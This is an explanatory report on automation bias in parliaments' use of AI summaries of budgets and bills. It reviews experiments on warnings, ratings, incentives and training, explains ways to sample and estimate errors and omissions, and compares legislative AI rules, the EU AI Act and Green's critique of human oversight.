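Most chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only such a generic line beneath some health conversations with a chatbot. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example. Some of the cards were specific to health, and some participants also read about how language models work.

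The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general ones, while the explanation of how models work had no clear effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the generic line, and the difference could be due to chance.

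The warnings made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship. Seeing the cards made people who knew more about AI more confident about when to use it, but made people who were less keen on analytical thinking less confident.

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their study does not show whether the warnings helped anyone catch a mistake. A parliament could still easily make its warnings more specific, for example by stating that summaries often leave out transfers between ministries, so that readers at least know what to look for.

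A warning can also be about a single answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had been trained to use AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models.

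Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so it can't show which helped. Still, it measured the quality of decisions, which is better evidence than a fall in trust.

A parliament could cheaply add similar lights to its summaries by having other models rate them. But AI raters tend to miss omissions, and a green light on a summary that omits the airline guarantee might make members less likely to look for it.

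Some designs try to mark omissions directly. *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* describes an experiment in which participants saw AI text with nothing highlighted, with likely errors and omissions highlighted, or with likely correct statements highlighted too. Highlighting helped people catch inaccuracies. A Fortune (2024) article about the experiment recommends "speed bumps, not speed barriers", so that checking doesn't use up all the time the AI saved.

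The highlighting was based on the user's request to the AI. If a member asks for a summary that covers guarantees and the summary mentions none, a tool could flag the gap. It would be less likely to flag an airline guarantee in an annex if the member asked only for "the main points".

### Rewards and feedback in the "cognitive surrender" experiments

People might check more carefully if they stood to lose something from mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in the last of three experiments at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as distinct from using AI like a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

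Participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a budget version, an agency might spend 110 million in total on staff and equipment, with 100 million more going to staff than to equipment. How much does it spend on equipment? Many people say 10 million, but the correct answer is 5 million, which leaves 105 million for staff, or 100 million more.

Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

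In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 had access to a chatbot, which they consulted for just over half the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

People who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

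People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which appeared even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

The second experiment tested time pressure by giving some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the others unlimited time. Everyone also answered one puzzle without AI. The figures for participants with the chatbot include only those who used it at least twice.

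| | Unlimited time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People in a hurry who got a right answer from the chatbot did better than people with unlimited time and no AI. This supports the case for giving summaries to members who have only minutes before a vote, provided the summaries are good. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong answers from the chatbot no more often when hurried (72.3%) than when not (74.6%).

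**Payment and feedback.** In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

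People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers with the bonus and feedback, compared with 20.0% without. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender but does not eliminate it.

The results are less favourable when compared with people's unaided accuracy. A wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without the bonus and feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by about 19 points with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). People became better at the puzzles, but the chatbot's mistakes did them no less harm. The increase from 12 to 19 may not be real, because the unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person.

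The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and both are hard to reproduce in a legislature. Members already have a reason to be accurate, but they rarely get prompt feedback. A parliament could provide that feedback in practice sessions by giving members summaries of old budgets and immediately telling them which errors they missed.

### Training

Teaching people that AI makes mistakes does not necessarily make them better at finding those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that illustrates this. In 2025, the researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received recommendations without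 errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

These doctors still relied too much on AI after 20 hours of training, which is probably more than most legislators would accept. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because all the doctors had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

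The doctors who benefited from traffic lights had also received AI training, so help at the moment of decision was evidently still useful after training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which such help improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand did.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how a language model works by playing the part of one during its training. They scored 55.2 on average on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also covered AI's limitations.

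*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that, after a short workshop, middle-school pupils using a chatbot for science problems were less likely than a control group to accept prompts that left out necessary information. They also asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was incomplete. This habit would help a committee researcher who might otherwise ask how a budget affects hospitals without attaching the budget, but noticing that a fluent answer has left something out is a different skill.

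*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then had them work with a chatbot on a diagnostic exercise. A parliament could test a similar course for committee staff by choosing at random who takes it first, then giving everyone budget summaries with planted errors and omissions. Some of the summaries should be accurate, to check that the course doesn't just teach people to reject everything.

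### Checking a random sample

Recchia's participants spent 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, checking a summary with 200 statements would take about 67 hours. Even at three minutes per statement, it would take ten hours. Staff might therefore check a random sample of the statements.

Suppose six of the 200 statements are wrong and staff compare 20 of the 200 with the budget. The chance that all six escape the sample is

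(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) × (175/195) ≈ 0.53.

The first fraction is the chance that the first wrong statement is among the 180 that staff don't check. Each later fraction is the chance that the next wrong statement is also unchecked, given that the earlier ones were. Staff therefore find at least one error about 47% of the time.

| Statements checked | Time at three minutes each | Chance of finding at least one error | Average number of errors found |
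|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 47% | 0.6 of 6 |
| 63 | just over 3 hours | 90% | 1.9 of 6 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 99% | 3 of 6 |
| 200 | 10 hours | 100% | 6 of 6 |

Finding no errors in a sample of a summary's statements is weak evidence that the whole summary is accurate. If 20 of the summary's 200 statements were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 11% of the time.

These figures also assume that staff recognise every error in the sample they check. If they recognise 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 47% to about 40%.

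Sampling is better for judging a tool than for correcting a summary. If staff check 20 statements in each of ten similar summaries, they are almost certain to find at least one error, but on average they find only six of the 60 errors in them. A member who plans to quote a figure in a hearing should check that figure, whether or not it was in the sample.

Staff draw the sample from statements in the summary, so it cannot reveal an omission, however large it is. They could confirm all 200 statements and still not know about the airline guarantee.

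Drawing random lines from the budget instead would not help much. If the budget has 3,000 lines and one describes the guarantee, a sample of 20 would include it less than 1% of the time. Most of the other lines in the sample would be details the summary was right to leave out.

Staff need to search the budget for items that change what the headline figures mean, such as guarantees, transfers between ministries, one-off income and the growth forecast. In an audit report, they would look for qualifications and for recommendations that the ministry has repeatedly ignored. They can then check whether the summary mentions each one. With better instructions, the summarising tool would omit fewer of these items.

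It is probably best to make this list before reading the summary, because people do better when they think before seeing an AI's suggestion. Someone who starts with the summary may look only for the subjects it covers. The list will still miss any kind of item its writer didn't think of, so a budget office analyst is better placed to write it than a newly elected member.

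## Rules, review procedures and training in legislatures

Most of the AI rules that legislatures have adopted make a person responsible for whatever a tool produces, and limit which tools staff may use and what information they may enter. Few specify what a reviewer must compare the output with, or require a record of the comparison. No legislature appears to require its staff to list a budget's guarantees, transfers and one-off income before they read an AI summary of it. Many of the rules apply only to employees, not to the members who vote.

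### The international guidelines

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) and the Inter-Parliamentary Union both published guidelines for parliaments in 2024. WFD's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) contains 40 recommendations from 22 scholars and parliamentary professionals in 16 countries. It warns that over-reliance on AI can create a false sense of security. To counter this, it suggests encouraging critical thinking and regularly surveying staff and members about how they perceive AI. Such surveys cost little, but they measure attitudes to AI rather than how much people rely on it.

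Another, more practical recommendation among the 40 is that AI text should supplement a parliament's original documents and never replace them. For a budget, a parliament could attach the estimates to any summary, so that a member who doubts a line such as "Funding rises 5%" can find the table of transfers. Fitsilis and colleagues knew of no parliament that had put this recommendation into practice.

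They also want parliaments to agree on minimum accuracy levels for AI tools. A minimum of 98% would allow four wrong statements in a summary of 200 statements. The summary could also meet this minimum while leaving out the airline guarantee.

The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* recommends that experts validate AI output, that auditors be able to examine the whole system, and that parliaments set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative work. Its *Ethical principles* also recommends that a parliament write measurable standards for how a tool may behave, test the tool against them, and name an official or body with the authority to withdraw it if it fails.

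The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) recommends that staff fill in a risk questionnaire before a project is approved, another during development and a third once the tool is in use. It also wants parliaments to analyse near misses as well as actual incidents. This is important for omissions because they leave few traces. If a clerk noticed that a summary omitted an airline guarantee and added it before the briefing went out, most offices would take no further action. A parliament that followed the IPU's advice would investigate why the tool missed the guarantee, and might discover that it never retrieves the last annex of any document.

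Neither organisation appears to have revised its guidelines since 2024. The IPU's *AI in Parliament resources* now also include a Maturity Framework to help parliaments adopt AI. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary. Spain's parliament drew on the IPU's guidelines to write its own, which were still awaiting final approval in February 2026, according to COSAC.

### Australia's budget office

The *AI transparency statement* of Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, last updated in February 2026, describes a human check on how the office registers requests from members of parliament for policy cost estimates. An AI tool copies the details of each request from a PDF into a registration form, and staff confirm that they are accurate before submitting the form.

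People can do this check well because the document is short, each box on the form has a right answer, and the original is at hand. Reviewing a budget summary is harder because the reviewer has to compare it with a thousand pages and judge what is missing.

Staff need formal approval to use AI, and the office keeps registers of approved tools and users. It blocks other AI platforms, shows staff a reminder before they open an approved one, and requires them to report faults. The registers show who may use a tool, but not whether anyone checked a particular output.

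The office also promises to make it obvious when people are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or when content is entirely AI-generated and nobody has reviewed it. This promise would not cover a briefing that AI drafted and an analyst skimmed. The gap may not matter much yet, because the office uses AI only for internal work, such as summarising meetings, and not to communicate directly with members.

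In June 2026 the Parliamentary Budget Office published a one-page strategy, *PBO strategic position on AI adoption*. Like most such documents, it commits the office to keeping people accountable for outputs and not letting AI make final decisions. More unusually, it warns of "AI-accelerated pressure that can erode quality and burn out staff".

Pressure to produce more briefings could make a rule on human review ineffective even if everyone follows it. Suppose an analyst writes two briefings a week and spends five hours on each. With AI drafts, managers might expect ten briefings in the same ten hours. The analyst would still review every briefing, as the rule requires, but would have only one hour for each to read the source, check the draft and correct it.

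### Trials in the UK Parliament

Committees in the UK Parliament receive large amounts of written evidence, and House of Lords staff have built an AI prototype to summarise it. Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, reports in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* that the prototype has shown potential and that staff will next test it with committees. Davies gives no figures on how often the summaries were wrong or incomplete.

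Staff could add a few submissions with fake references, like the Australian ones, to those tests and see whether anyone notices. Even a faithful summary of such a submission could make matters worse, because a short summary would probably leave out the footnotes. Members would then read the invented finding without the reference that might have exposed it.

Parliament has also paused the full rollout of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, over confidentiality rather than accuracy. Copilot can find documents through old sharing links, so a user might see material protected by parliamentary privilege. Staff are checking the permissions. Parliament still aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027 and is agreeing criteria for judging the results, with a focus on value for money and team productivity. Productivity is a risky measure because a team that stops checking AI summaries will appear to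 work faster.

Davies also noticed that people involved in the same AI project often describe its results differently. To prevent this, she drafted eight questions for digital staff, users and a manager to answer together before a project begins. The questions cover what problem the project should solve, who will lead it, how long it might take, what it will cost and where the groups might disagree.

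The second question is whether a project needs AI at all, or whether changing the process would be enough. The House of Commons office that edits members' written questions has recently received more than 500 on some days, compared with about 300 in the past. Developers spent several months on the problem, partly to see whether AI could edit the questions, but the office eventually decided to apply fewer editing rules. The same reasoning favours a standard table of guarantees in the budget over a tool that searches for them.

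None of the eight questions covers how often the tool is wrong or whether users notice its errors. Technical assessments appear only in the seventh, which is about cost and benefits. A ninth could be about how many planted errors users caught in a trial.

### How the Congressional Research Service changed its plan

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) seemed likely to adopt the most familiar kind of human review, in which AI drafts a summary and an analyst revises it. In March 2024 it was developing five models to summarise bills, and its interim director hoped to introduce them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024).

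The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years and judged the results on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, FedScoop reports. After few of the results passed, its director, Donfried, told a member of Congress that she was not confident in the accuracy of AI analysis, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

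CRS has divided the work of summarising a bill into steps, to see which of them AI could do. An early step is to identify the bills that will reach a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. Mistakes at this step are easier to notice than mistakes in a summary. If the tool overlooks a bill, members will find that it has no summary, but a member who reads a bad summary may never know that something is missing.

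The service is still pursuing AI summaries and plans to test five commercial models in fiscal year 2027. It would also like to train a model on legislative data if Congress pays for it. The Library of Congress, which CRS is part of, has requested $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

Members can get AI summaries elsewhere. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, from the hearing at which Donfried reported the poor results, describes a tool that Representative Keith Self's staff had built to summarise new bills. The tool may be good, but nothing suggests that it has to meet the standards CRS applied to its own.

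### House and Senate rules

The US House adopted an AI policy in August 2024. Its chief administrative officer assesses each tool, and the Committee on House Administration then approves it for particular uses, ExecutiveGov reports. The two chambers approve different tools. House staff may use Claude, for example, but Senate staff may not, according to AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*.

The House also forbids staff to give chatbots constituents' information, create deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or use it to finalise legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The ban on finalising legislation with AI is the closest to a rule against automation bias. It requires a person to have the final say on a bill but not to check anything in particular, so someone who approves an AI draft after two minutes has probably complied. It also doesn't cover summaries, and the staff member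 who pasted Claude's reply into the public record broke no House rule.

In theory, staff who break the rules could lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines or prison. Nobody the Washington Post interviewed knew of this happening. The House mostly depends on staff to report their colleagues or themselves.

Disclosure rules are weaker still. According to the Committee on House Administration, the US House's standards for official messages to constituents did not require members to disclose AI-generated information in early 2024, when a House commission agreed to review the standards.

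Both chambers encourage each office to write its own policy. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, prohibits using AI to create "fabricated quotes, statistics, or sources". This would stop a dishonest aide, but an aide who trusts a chatbot too much doesn't know when it has fabricated a source. To prevent that mistake, the office would have to require staff to open every source before citing it.

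Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has one of the more demanding AI policies that reporters have described. Staff must take AI training, and they can use AI to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as speeches. The office also makes unannounced spot checks.

| | Who checks | Against what | What the institution records | When it discloses AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian budget office, costing requests | Staff, before submitting each one | The original PDF | Approved tools and users, and faults that staff report | For chatbots, and for AI content that nobody has reviewed |
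| CRS, trial summaries | The service itself | Its four standards | The share of results that met them | In public testimony about the trial |
| US House offices | Each office decides | Nothing specific | No central record of checks is known | Not required in messages to constituents in early 2024 |
| Senator Slotkin's office | The office, in spot checks | Its own AI policy | Not public | Not public |

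### What a record of checks could show

If reviewers write down the faults they find, a parliament can estimate how many they miss. Suppose two analysts check the same budget summary without consulting each other. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds ten, and six faults appear on both lists. The second analyst has therefore found half of the first one's faults. If that analyst catches about half of all faults, and has found ten, the summary contains about 20:

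total faults ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together, the analysts have found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find. For example, both analysts may fail to check the annex with the airline guarantee, and comparing their lists would not reveal the omission. Even so, the method gives a parliament a rough measure of how well its reviewers find faults, which a register of approved tools cannot provide. It requires two analysts only for an occasional sample of summaries.

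### Rules that bind staff but not members

On 14 November 2025, the Chancellery of the Sejm, which runs the administration of Poland's lower house of parliament, adopted binding rules on its employees' use of AI. The rules cover any AI system an employee uses for the Chancellery's work, whether it is part of ordinary office software, developed in-house, open-source or bought from a supplier, according to COSAC. An annex gives examples of permitted and prohibited uses and describes the risks.

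The rules' breadth is sensible, because word processors and search engines now include AI features that staff may not think of as AI tools. But the rules apply only to the Chancellery's employees, so they don't cover a member of the Sejm who uses a chatbot at home to read the budget.

No employer can dismiss elected members for breaking an office policy, and members guard their freedom to decide how to prepare for a vote. The US House has extended its AI principles to members, but only "if they choose to incorporate this technology into their operations", as POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* quotes the text. The French Senate has adopted an AI charter that covers senators' activity as well as the administration, but its stated aim of ethical use is harder to enforce than a list of banned tools.

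Parliaments can still influence what members do by choosing which tools to pay for, what instructions those tools follow and whether a link to the estimates appears beside each summary. Even a member who ignores every guideline would see the link. These choices don't affect members who use their own chatbot, a practice that the IPU's *Generic risks and biases* calls "shadow AI".

A constitutional amendment proposed in California would bind members directly. It would prohibit the use of AI tools to draft legislation, according to Focal News' *California Lawmaker Proposes Constitutional Amendment to Bar AI From Drafting Legislation* (2026). KCLU's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported on the proposal in December 2026. To take effect, the amendment would need the support of two-thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters.

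A ban on using AI to draft bills would prevent some of the problems that lawyers in the US House have complained about. It would be hard to enforce, because an aide can retype a chatbot's text, and it might make people less willing to admit where a draft came from. It would also do little about automation bias in budget scrutiny, because a member could still read only an AI summary of the budget before voting on a bill written without AI.

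### Training for members and staff

Members get less training than staff. Only seven of the 36 chambers that answered COSAC's questionnaire had trained both members and staff. Cyprus's parliament has given its staff a practical workshop on everyday uses of AI and a seminar on critical thinking and AI's ethical and social effects. In the Dutch Senate, nearly half the employees joined a pilot of public AI tools that was partly inspired by the EU's AI literacy requirements.

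AEI reports that official training is scarce in the US Congress because the IT departments don't want to tell offices how to use AI tools and prefer to let each member decide. The POPVOX Foundation has filled some of the gap by going from office to office to teach members and staff.

Wilson (2026) asked Congress in March to create a permanent office called C-TECH. It would begin with six staff, who would run training sessions, hold office hours and prepare practical resources for members' offices and committees. Congress has 535 voting members, so each of the six would serve about 90 members' offices, before counting committees. They could visit each office occasionally, but they could not sit with its staff while they check a budget summary.

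Wilson wants the office's main message to be that AI should add to human work, not replace it. Few people in Congress would disagree, but agreeing may not change how they read AI output. The doctors in Pakistan still relied too much on AI after 20 hours of training. No legislature appears to have published a course in which members look for omissions in a real budget. The closest example is Idaho's budget-summary exercise, which is for legislative staff.

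### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias
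- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it.

Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is to make users aware of it, which is the easiest part of the article to comply with and probably the least effective. A supplier might comply by displaying a warning. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated monitor could fail and usually followed it anyway. The ability to disregard the output is more useful, but only to a reader who has some reason to doubt it.

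Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and it almost certainly does not cover a tool that summarises budgets for a parliament. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component in one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Under justice and democratic processes, the annex lists tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum or how people vote in one. A member's vote on the budget is neither an election nor a referendum, and a summarising tool is supposed to inform that vote rather than influence it.

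Fitsilis and colleagues write that the Act classes some parliamentary uses of AI as high-risk. This could apply to a tool that screens applicants for jobs in parliament, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, but the list doesn't cover AI-generated summaries.

Article 14 is not yet in force, even for the systems it covers. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A parliament that wants Article 14's protections for its summarising tool can write them into the contract now. It could also improve on them, for example by requiring the supplier to show how many deliberate omissions typical users notice in test summaries.

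### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm could do harm if that person can't do the job. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

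All of them assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly can't. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

He then argues that the policies are worse than useless because they legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, instead of asking whether to use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that official rather than on the supplier or the managers who bought the tool.

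A parliament could easily rely on human review to make up for a poor AI tool. Suppose its AI-generated summaries leave out a third of the important caveats in the budget. Members who are told that a researcher reviews every summary may check less themselves. If the researcher notices few of the missing caveats, the parliament will still be using a poor tool, and the researcher can be blamed for its errors.

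Green accepts that governments may use algorithms, but he wants an agency to justify using one and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He wants the public or its representatives to review that case before the agency adopts the tool.

One explanation for failed oversight is that institutions design it badly. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes arrangements that democracies already use for people they don't fully trust, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Even a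 well-intentioned researcher lacks the necessary information if they have only ten minutes and no copy of the annexes.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that an official cannot check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a budget analyst can compare a summary with the budget. The lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel caught errors in AI drafts because they had the expertise and the original laws. Such checks work better for wrong figures than for omissions, which even a good analyst may overlook.

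A more practical objection is that people will use AI whatever the institution decides. Slotkin told the Washington Post that she would not put her "head in the sand" and pretend her young staff wouldn't find new uses for it. If a parliament spends two years gathering evidence before it approves a tool, members may spend those years using chatbots with no oversight. That risk is a reason to test quickly, but Green's requirement would still apply to any tool the parliament buys and recommends.

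The Congressional Research Service (CRS) came close to what Green wants. It tested the models before using them for official summaries, told an elected committee in public how badly the models had done, and changed its plan. It did not test how well analysts would correct the drafts, perhaps because so few were worth correcting.

### Measures with results and measures without

The CRS trial is the clearest case of a legislature measuring the quality of AI summaries, though it evaluated the tools and not a safeguard. The House of Commons has estimated the time saved by an AI search tool that helps staff find duplicate questions, but the estimates vary. Australia's budget office reports that its form-filling tool reduces errors from manual retyping, but it has not published a figure.

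Legislatures have adopted the other measures without published evidence that they prevent mistakes. These include registers of approved tools, bans on finalising legislation with AI, spot checks, disclosure rules and staff training. Some may work well. Spot checks, for example, could make staff more careful even if they rarely catch mistakes. Most of these measures also serve other purposes, such as protecting confidential information, and may be worth having for that reason alone.

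These rules largely omit the procedures that have reduced over-reliance in experiments. No legislature is known to make readers record their own view before they see an AI summary, or to show a reliability rating beside each statement.

The UK Parliament could test one of these procedures as it expands its use of Copilot. It could randomly divide the 1,000 users into two equal groups and train one group to write down their questions about a budget before opening the summary. Everyone would then read a summary of an old budget, after staff had removed a guarantee from the summary. If 50% of the untrained group and 60% of the trained group noticed the omission, the trial would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 in each, Parliament would have enough even if a fifth dropped out.
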